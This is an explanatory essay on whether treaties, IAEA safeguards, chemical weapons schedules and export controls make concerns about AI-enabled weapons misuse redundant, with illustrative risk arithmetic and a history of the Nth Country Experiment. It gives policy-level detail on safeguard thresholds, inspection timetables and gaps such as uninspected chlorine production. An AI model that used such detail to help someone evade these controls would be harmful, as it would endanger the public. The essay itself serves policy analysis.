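# Do existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons make concerns about AI misuse redundant?

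## What do the existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons act on?

"Controls" here means the treaties, inspections, export rules, physical protection and criminal laws that states use to restrict nuclear and chemical weapons. Most of them are older than any AI system now in use. The two main treaties are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed countries and prohibits its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members.

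When general-purpose AI models became able to answer technical questions in chemistry, physics and engineering, people began to ask whether somebody could use one to build a weapon. Some reply that existing controls make this concern redundant, since a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. Others argue that the controls rely on expertise being scarce, weapons work being visible and dangerous substances being known in advance, and that AI weakens all three conditions. Which side is right depends a good deal on what the controls physically act on.

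Existing controls act on the material of a weapon, the equipment for making it, the knowledge needed to make it, and the signs that reveal an intention or activity. Nuclear controls focus almost entirely on material. The material for a chemical weapon is often an ordinary industrial product, so the law has to rely on the purpose for which someone holds it.

### The nuclear treaty and its inspectors

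The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) explains that the treaty also requires these states to accept inspections to verify that their nuclear energy programmes are not used to make weapons. In return, the treaty promises them help with civilian nuclear technology and, more vaguely, disarmament by the nuclear powers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Carl Robichaud, who traces this history in the magazine Asterisk, thinks the number is so low mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against acquiring them, with the treaty's rules and pressures adding to the disadvantages.

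The civilian half of the bargain creates the inspection problem. A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both fissile materials come from plants that also serve electricity generation. Enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining this material as the hardest step towards a weapon, and designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, so inspectors can track them unusually well. Knowledge was harder to guard, and according to Robichaud it stopped being secret early.

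The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects nuclear material under a system called safeguards. A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility, starting with preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, and inspectors later check the design against the actual building. The operator records every receipt, shipment and loss. The plant periodically takes inventory, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count and measure themselves.

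Inspectors check fuel assemblies and other separate items largely by counting them. Powders and liquids are harder to check because every measurement has some error, so the records never exactly match the stock. Statisticians then have to judge whether the difference, called material unaccounted for, is larger than measurement error can explain. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what has moved. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories then examine single particles from the cloths, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, whose isotopes show what kind of work was done in the room. The IAEA (2025) reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

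When a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors must report it to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. VCDNP counted six such cases up to 2022. The agency cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that it supplies information, and the Security Council decides on sanctions or military action.

### How much material, how soon, and with what chance of detection

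Inspectors plan to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 75 kg of the isotope, and the material would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

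Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these numbers allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often read them that way. The United States Department of Energy, which starts from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it used the same figure. The agency is chronically short of money, so its member states treat the number as a political matter as well as a technical one.

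The IAEA schedules inspections according to how quickly diverted material could be turned into bomb components. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium that needs further enrichment. These estimates assume that the conversion plant already exists, that its processes have been tested, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are finished and working.

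The timetable assumes that the adversary has all the skill the job requires, on the premise that the agency can never rule this out. A control that does not depend on skill being scarce loses little effectiveness if AI makes skill easier to acquire.

Inspectors do not measure every item, so they also have to choose a target probability of detecting a diversion. An advisory group proposed targets in 1977. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such. The target usually quoted from that period is a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Today the agency sets its targets state by state.

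The IAEA gives the basic formula for turning such a target into a workload:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of items to measure, N is the number in the store, and β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. D is the number of items that a diverter would have to empty to collect the goal amount. In an imaginary store of 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, the goal amount of 8 kg is four cans, so D is 4. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1 and the inspectors must measure 44 cans. For a 50 per cent chance, they need to measure only 16. The formula leaves out measurement error. In practice, inspectors divide the sample among several methods, some better at finding an empty can and others at finding one that is slightly short.

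### Looking for what a state has not declared

An audit of declared stocks cannot detect material at an undeclared plant. A standard safeguards agreement legally covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but inspectors long concentrated on the sites the state had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA's members agreed on a supplement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on more of its activities, including uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialised equipment, and must let inspectors into more places at shorter notice. Even so, the first hint of a secret site tends to come from outside these reports and inspections. Baker describes inspectors as relying on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, along with more limited information of their own.

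The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, 144 of which also had the Additional Protocol in force. The agency's most favourable finding about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that 75 states have this finding and another 63 are still being evaluated. The agency can conclude much less without access, as the IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January about material that Iran itself had declared.

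To decide where to inspect, IAEA analysts work out every plausible route by which a given state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, and how long each would take. They sort the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA inspects more heavily where a route is short or involves sensitive material.

These estimates take knowledge into account. For secret plants, the analysts use a model facility with standard processing times. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped to define this model and to specify the industrial base, equipment, knowledge and technology a state would need to build and run such a plant. An AI system that made some of this knowledge easier to get could therefore, in principle, shorten a route, and the inspection plan would not reflect the change until the agency next reviewed what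 the state can do.

### Equipment lists and guarded stores

Exporting countries tightened their controls on nuclear equipment after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members, drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a demand for safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has issued guidelines since 1978. Part 1 covers nuclear material, reactors and plant built specially for nuclear work. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, which have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a weapon. Both parts also cover related technology, and Part 2 includes software. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, and take effect when participating governments write them into their export laws and officials refuse licences.

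IAEA safeguards verify what governments do, but they don't prevent the theft of existing nuclear material. A seal on a container helps an inspector detect whether someone has opened it, but doesn't keep thieves out. The state that holds the material is responsible for guarding it under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. The original treaty dealt mainly with international transport, and a 2005 amendment extended it to material and facilities inside a country.

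The degree of protection depends on the amount of material. The highest class, Category I, begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA recommends keeping such material in an inner secured area within an outer one, with guards around the clock and a rule that nobody works alone in the inner area. These thresholds are a quarter of the significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of the one for uranium, so full protection starts well before a store holds what the IAEA would count as enough for one weapon.

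### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose, inspections by list

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention for 193 member states. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, so there is no longer a declared stockpile that someone could steal from.

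Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, not by a list of chemicals. Any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical from which a toxic agent can be made) counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and defence against chemical weapons. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, covers poisons that nobody has thought of yet as well as known ones such as mustard gas.

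Inspectors, on the other hand, do need a list, and the Convention has one in three schedules:

- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, among them sarin and mustard gas. A country may keep no more than one tonne of these altogether, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 holds toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, generally on a modest scale.
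- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, a gas of the First World War and now an ingredient in plastics manufacture, is one of them. Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections can follow above 200 tonnes.

Companies report their scheduled chemicals to a national authority, which sends the declarations to the OPCW. Inspectors visit some of the plants, check that the activity matches the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. The system also covers larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since much of their equipment could be used for other purposes.

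Beyond these routine visits, the OPCW can send fact-finding missions after an alleged attack, and any member can demand a challenge inspection of another. According to Wasil and colleagues, a challenge inspection can take place at about twelve hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse it. But no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

The ban on chemical weapons covers chlorine when it is used as a weapon, but routine inspections do not cover its production. Waterworks disinfect with chlorine, plastics makers use millions of tonnes of it, and it is on none of the three schedules. The rule for larger plants that make unlisted chemicals covers only organic compounds, and chlorine is an element, so a factory that makes nothing else does not have to declare itself to the OPCW and receives no routine inspections. Yet the German army used chlorine as a weapon at Ypres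 in 1915, and OPCW investigators have found that attackers used it in Syria a century later. Chlorine legally becomes a chemical weapon when someone fills a munition with it to hurt people. No inspection checks for that intention, though police, intelligence officers or a suspicious supplier might discover it.

Separate export controls cover trade in precursors and equipment. During the Iran–Iraq war in the 1980s, it emerged that Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western firms through ordinary commerce. Australia called a meeting of exporting countries in 1985, and the Australia Group, now some forty governments and the European Union, has kept common export lists since. The lists cover precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment such as certain reactors and valves, and related technology and software. They include some precursors that are not on any of the Convention's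 schedules. As with the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, national governments apply the lists through export licensing.

### Individuals and groups

The NPT binds only states, so a terrorist group cannot sign it, and the IAEA does not independently audit private persons. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by obliging its members to write its prohibitions into their criminal law. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extended that approach to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to every UN member, whatever treaties it has joined. The Council adopted it a few months after a black market in enrichment technology run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was exposed.

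UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states not to support non-state actors who seek nuclear or chemical weapons. States must ban these actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using the weapons, and must account for and guard related materials and control their export. A Council committee collects reports and matches countries that need help with those offering it, but it has no inspectors. In practice, the resolution's strength depends on the customs service, police and courts of the country where someone is trying to build a weapon.

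Those services also do most of the watching for the fourth target, signs of intent or activity. A group that wants a weapon has to buy things, rent space, recruit and communicate, and each step gives somebody a chance to notice.

### Knowledge

Knowledge is the least protected of the four. The strictest rule is probably in the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government declassifies it. In 1979, the government used the Act to win a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources. It dropped the case within months, after a newspaper published similar material.

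Export rules cover technology as well as goods, so sending controlled blueprints abroad or training a foreign engineer in a controlled process can require a licence. But both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Other laws cover some of what the export rules leave out. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to assist anyone, in any way, in what it prohibits, and American law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, intending that the lesson be used for a violent crime. Teaching the same material in a university course without that intention is legal.

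An AI model trained only on public text can therefore pass on much information that export rules never restricted. Judging how much this adds to the danger depends on two ideas that recur in the debate.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the term, gave the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from the equations of balance. If weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a beginner with perfect instructions would still be far from able to make a weapon, and the weak controls on written knowledge matter less than they seem to. If an AI model can coach a person through mistakes as they happen, some of that protection may be lost.

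Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with everything else already available to them, including search engines, textbooks and colleagues. A trained chemist may get no uplift from a model's answer, even if it is correct and alarming. A novice could get a good deal from being told where a procedure went wrong, even if the answer seems dull.

The controls differ most in what has to be true of the adversary for them to work.

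| Control | What it acts on | What has to be true of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards on declared material | Material | A state that takes fissile material from stocks on the books; the timetable already allows for a skilled one |
| Additional Protocol | Signs of undeclared activity | A state whose secret work leaves traces and takes long enough for somebody to find them |
| Nuclear suppliers' lists | Equipment, special materials, related technology | Cannot make the goods at home and must buy from a country that enforces the lists |
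| Physical protection | Fissile material in stores and in transit | Has to steal the material, and cannot overpower or corrupt the guards |
| Chemical schedules, declarations and inspections | Listed chemicals and larger chemical plants | Works with known chemicals, in quantities or at sites that come under inspection |
| General purpose criterion | Any toxic chemical, according to purpose | Betrays the purpose in time, or fears punishment |
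| Australia Group lists | Precursors, equipment, related technology | Needs foreign suppliers, and needs goods that are on the lists |
| Resolution 1540 | Individuals and groups, through national law | Operates where the state enforces its own laws |
| Police and intelligence work | Signs of intent or activity | Buys, recruits or communicates in ways that somebody notices |
| Classification and technology-transfer rules | Knowledge | Lacks expertise and cannot assemble it from open sources |

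## What does the redundancy claim say, and when would it be valid?

The redundancy claim is that existing controls cover the weapons harms that AI misuse could cause. In its strongest form, the argument is that a weapon takes material, equipment and undetected work as well as knowledge, and an AI model can supply only the knowledge. Guards and export officials do the same job wherever an attacker learned chemistry, so if they can stop a trained chemist, they can stop a beginner with a chatbot. Any failure to stop the chemist is a weakness that existed before AI, and governments should fix it whatever AI turns out to do.

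Whether the redundancy claim is valid depends largely on what "stop" means. A control that lets one skilled attacker in a hundred through may be good enough while skilled attackers are rare. If AI makes them common, more will get through, even though the control still stops 99 in a hundred.

The authors who come nearest to the redundancy claim each defend only part of it, and several of them are writing about biological weapons. Their arguments amount to three positions:

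- **No added capability:** AI tells people nothing that they could not already find out.
- **Absorbed capability:** AI does help an attacker, but the attacker still fails, because the existing controls block some other step.
- **Wrong remedy:** AI does increase the danger, but rules on AI are a poor way to reduce it.

People who take the wrong-remedy position usually argue for spending more on the older controls. They accept that the danger has grown, so strictly speaking they are not making a redundancy claim.

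### Does AI add any capability?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the no-added-capability position. They expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do, but they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) lists AI as one of several factors that can make weapons of mass destruction easier for a country to acquire. Another is having more physics PhDs, and governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons. But the essay mainly argues against an "IAEA for AI". It treats the danger of unskilled people learning to make weapons as serious, and leaves open whether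 that danger is real or hypothetical.

Other sceptics put the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* complains that people who want to regulate AI for this reason often fail to explain how it would make novel bioweapons so much easier for untrained people to develop. Strait, Anwar and colleagues (including Kapoor) argue that nobody can answer the question confidently without a sound theoretical account of how AI would increase the risk. These demands are reasonable, but they don't show that AI has no effect.

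Researchers usually frame the question as one of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step test of marginal risk for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attacker, the risk that exists without the model, and the existing defences. The analyst then assesses the evidence that the model adds to the risk and how easily defenders could adapt, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

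Existing defences can pass or fail this test. Email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. But Kapoor and colleagues note that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police. The police have limited time to enforce the laws against this material, and the same could be true of those who enforce weapons controls.

They applied the test to seven published analyses of misuse, including one on biosecurity, and judged that the incomplete ones did not by themselves show any added risk. They also said the gaps did not make those analyses wrong.

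Another difficulty is deciding what to compare a model with. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework compares the company's models with the tools available in 2021 (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Other developers and evaluators compare a new model with web searches or with models already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations have no shared baseline. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

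Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. If each release helps an attacker 10 per cent more than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the help has grown about 2.6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends deciding first what level of risk is tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to judging open-weight models against earlier releases, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. The claim that AI as a whole adds no capability can therefore be false even when each new model adds almost none beyond its predecessor.

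### Would the controls absorb it?

Narayanan and Kapoor also state the absorbed-capability position, writing that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, "will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism".

The corresponding premise for nuclear weapons appears in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, where Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that governments physically prevent other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons by controlling access to fissile material. They were explaining why IAEA-style inspections would not work for AI, which has no such ingredient, and were not discussing terrorists' use of chatbots. But if lack of fissile material is an absolute barrier, it stops attackers no matter how much they know. The premise is much weaker for chemical weapons, because chlorine can serve as one.

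Narayanan and Kapoor call today's defences "also effective", but they do not say that these are sufficient. They want the defences "adapted and strengthened" for attacks that use AI, and they repeat the old complaint that governments spend far too little on risks such as pandemics.

### Are rules on AI the wrong remedy?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly make the wrong-remedy argument. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Whether an answer does harm depends on what the user combines it with, and the model often has no access to that information. They conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attacker tries to act. For biological weapons, they suggest placing defences at procurement and screening.

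In their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI poses misuse risks and may lower some barriers to information. They doubt that restricting models can gain more than a few months, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. Instead they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and using AI to assess the risks of new compounds. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps before attackers do. These proposals would be unnecessary if existing controls already covered everything.

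The essay in AI Frontiers likewise argues for upgrading and working through the institutions that already govern most uses of AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes technical safeguards, which developers build into a model or the system around it, from societal safeguards such as physical controls and supply-chain security. The wrong-remedy argument is about how to divide effort between the two, and it can be right even if AI has made an attack much more likely.

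### The counter-claim

The counter-claim is that AI weakens the assumptions behind the controls. The US Department of Homeland Security made a version of it in a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which President Biden requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed the report in April 2024 and published it in June, according to MeriTalk.

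Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes a DHS office's central concern about "known limitations in existing U.S. biological and chemical security regulations and enforcement". The office thought that these limitations, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. It believed that the controls already had gaps and that AI would let more people exploit them, which is a different objection from saying that AI can defeat a sound control.

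According to Axios, in *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security expected AI to make it easier to start designing new molecules. In its report, the department also acknowledged that some chemical and biological models of the time often failed and produced made-up answers. Access to a laboratory remained an obstacle, but the department warned that customers of "cloud labs", which run experiments on remote instruction, might be able to develop weapon components unnoticed.

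The office recommended measures aimed at AI as well as closer oversight of remote laboratories. The AI measures included a standard framework for testing models before release, better protection of model weights against theft, and tighter limits on access to specialised tools, such as software that works out how to make a given molecule. These recommendations go beyond closing the gaps, which a defender of the redundancy claim could say is all the government needs to do.

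There was less evidence for the counter-claim on nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department warning about all four kinds of attack, but the department criticized existing regulation only on biological and chemical security. Javed Ali, a former White House counterterrorism official, told ABC News that he expected AI to help more with research and theoretical design than with making and using weapons, "especially with respect to nuclear weapons" (Barr, 2024, *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*). His view on nuclear weapons is therefore fairly close to the absorbed-capability position.

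### Multiplying the chances

A small calculation shows how far a bottleneck in one place protects against improvement in another. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 100 groups try to make a weapon over some period. Each has a 0.1 chance of having the necessary knowledge. A group with the knowledge has a 0.01 chance of getting the material, and a group with both has a 0.5 chance of staying undetected until it succeeds. Multiplying gives the expected number of successes:

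100 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05

That is one success in twenty such periods, on average. Now let AI give every group the knowledge and leave the rest alone:

100 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5

The average is now one success in every two periods, and the chance of at least one success in a given period rises from about 5 per cent to about 39 per cent. Getting the material is still by far the hardest step, and 99 groups in 100 still fail at it. This bottleneck keeps the average number of successes low in both cases, but it does not reduce the tenfold increase between them.

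The redundancy claim can still be valid under this calculation in two cases. The first is that knowledge was never scarce. If 90 groups in 100 already had it, AI could raise the expected number of successes from 0.45 to at most 0.5. This is the no-added-capability position expressed in numbers, and it is not very reassuring, because the danger would already have been high without AI.

The claim also holds if controls make the material so hard to get that expected successes stay tiny even after AI multiplies them by ten. With a one-in-a-million chance of getting the material, expected successes rise only from 0.000005 to 0.00005.

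How small the expected number of successes must be depends on the harm each would cause. Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication for biological attacks, but also multiply by the harm from each success. If a nuclear attack killed 100,000 people, an expected 0.00005 successes would mean five expected deaths per period. A chemical attack that killed ten people would produce the same figure with 0.5 expected successes. A government might therefore reasonably tolerate a higher chance of a chemical attack than of a nuclear one.

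### What if AI changes more than knowledge?

AI may also affect the number of attempts, access to material and the chance of detection. The table varies these inputs, again with invented numbers.

| Illustrative case | Attempts | Has the knowledge | Gets the material | Stays undetected | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| AI gives every group the knowledge | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
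| Attempts also double | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attempts double, and so does the chance of getting material | 200 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Every group has the knowledge, but material is ten times harder to get | 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Every group has the knowledge, but only one in twenty stays undetected | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

AI can't raise the chance of any step above 100%, so in this example it can multiply the chance of having the knowledge by at most ten, and the chance of staying undetected by at most two. The chance of getting the material could in principle rise a hundredfold, so even modest help with that step would be more worrying than it sounds.

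There may also be more than one way to obtain material, and Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as a single barrier understates the risk. If three independent routes each have a 0.01 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 0.03. AI could therefore make this step easier by revealing another route, even without making any existing route easier. This matters more for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, because many substances are toxic.

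People may also try more often if a weapon seems within reach. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, includes this effect in a model of individuals who try to start an epidemic. He considers a future AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, he assumes that the share able to make a virus rises from about 1 to 11 per cent and that the rate at which they try doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year.

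Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1 per cent. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. The ranges are very wide. Righetti's runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the change and from 0.15 to 13 per cent after it. These figures rest largely on judgement, and viruses are a different problem from plutonium or nerve agents. But the estimates show that someone can assume attacks are very rare and still expect AI to make a large difference.

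The last two rows of the table support the wrong-remedy position. If governments make the material ten times harder to get, or the police become ten times better at catching those who try, either change cancels the whole effect of AI without restricting any model. AI may even help with this. The Homeland Security report, as Axios describes it, suggested using machine pattern recognition to spot an attack in preparation. The multiplication does not show whether making either change would be cheaper or easier than restricting AI.

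The example also has a weakness, and correcting it would favour the redundancy claim. It gives every group with the knowledge the same chance of getting the material, but the ten groups that had the knowledge before AI are probably not typical. They may have had more money, better contacts and more patience. Suppose the other 90, once AI has taught them, have only a 0.001 chance of getting the material. They would add 0.045 expected successes to the original 0.05, so the total would slightly less than double. The tenfold rise holds only if the newcomers are as capable as the original ten in every other way.

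Anterola and colleagues address this by estimating the chances separately for each type of attacker. They agree that even very large gains in knowledge may add little to the overall chance of a biological attack while the physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. But they think this limit is temporary, because AI design tools and laboratory automation are already making some of those steps easier.

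### Why the same arithmetic leads to opposite conclusions

Researchers were multiplying probabilities in this way long before chatbots, and they disagreed on the answer. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) calculated a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade from one set of inputs he considered plausible. According to BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank, those inputs included two capable groups, each with a 0.3 chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or its material. That makes about six attempts in ten years, so each would need roughly a one in eighteen chance of success to produce Bunn's figure.

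The political scientist John Mueller draws the opposite conclusion. As Kwok summarises the argument, Mueller relies on work by Michael Levi in which terrorists must complete some twenty steps, and failure at any one of them ends the plot. A group might manage each step, but managing all of them is nearly impossible. If each step had an even chance of success, about one attempt in a million would succeed. If AI made five of the steps certain to succeed, the chance would rise 32-fold, to about one in 33,000.

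Bunn offered his model as a way to make assumptions explicit, and acknowledged that it could not remove the uncertainty. For the redundancy claim, the important assumption is how likely a group is to succeed once it has all the knowledge it needs. If the chance is one in 33,000 and groups make six attempts a decade, a government could reasonably ignore AI's contribution to nuclear terrorism. If the chance is closer to Bunn's one in eighteen, a government could not reasonably ignore it unless the groups already had all the knowledge that AI could give them.

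## If anyone could learn to design a nuclear weapon, would control of fissile material still stop terrorists?

The argument that existing controls make concerns about AI misuse redundant is strongest for nuclear weapons, because an AI model that can explain bomb design still cannot supply fissile material. Bomb design may never have been very secret. An American weapons laboratory tested this in the 1960s by asking a few young physicists to design a bomb from published information.

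### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons. American analysts called the question of who would be next the "Nth country" problem. In May that year the Livermore laboratory in California began an experiment to see whether capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the laboratory ran it.

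The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates and worked on the problem half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The participants could read anything unclassified, which by then included about twenty years of published work on nuclear physics, reactors and explosives. They could also ask for computing and technical help, and senior staff acted as the support teams a real country would have. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified papers, the laboratory required all these exchanges to be in writing so that nobody could give the team a hint by raising an eyebrow.

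The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year, but the physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about two and a half years and three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it interested them more, and wrote that they could have finished the easier type much sooner.

Nobody built the device, but the laboratory put the design through a "hypothetical test", and two of its physicists wrote a critique of how it would perform. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Outsiders cannot check this verdict because the government has censored most of the critique. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts do not share the designers' confidence that they succeeded.

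The experiment left most of a weapons programme untested. The team had no plutonium and did not have to make any. An appendix to the report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, at the prices of the time, and would need several hundred staff. The physicists wrote that judging how hard the whole task would be for a country was "clearly outside the scope" of their work. A terrorist group's situation would have been even further from what they studied.

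They were also unusually able. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints. The experiment showed that the necessary written knowledge was public, but not how much tacit knowledge turning the design into a working device would take.

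The rules made the task harder in one respect than it would be for a real team. Frank noted that the three could not discuss their ideas with other specialists, so they missed the criticism that usually improves such work. A capable AI model might supply some of that criticism. It might also help people find what matters in a large technical literature, which takes skill. The government still withholds the list of publications the team used, though every item on it was unclassified.

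### How hard would a crude bomb be for terrorists?

The best-known assessment of what terrorists could do is Bunn and Wier's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006). They concluded that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest operations a terrorist group could attempt, but that a capable, well-organised group with enough fissile material might manage it. They considered it "virtually inconceivable" that such a group could make the material itself. They cite a 1998 report in which the US Department of Defense attributed 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon to producing the material.

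The remaining source is material that a state has already made. Bunn and Wier thought it unlikely that a government would deliberately give any to terrorists, because others might trace it back and retaliate. They worried more about theft. When they wrote, the world had more than 2,300 tons of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, spread over hundreds of buildings in more than forty countries. Security ranged, in their words, "from excellent to appalling". The IAEA had recorded eighteen confirmed seizures of stolen material, and nobody knew how many thefts had gone unnoticed.

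Bunn and Wier rely heavily on official studies for the claim that terrorists who obtained fissile material could build a device. In one of them, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1977 that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". Other government studies reached similar conclusions before the attacks of September 2001.

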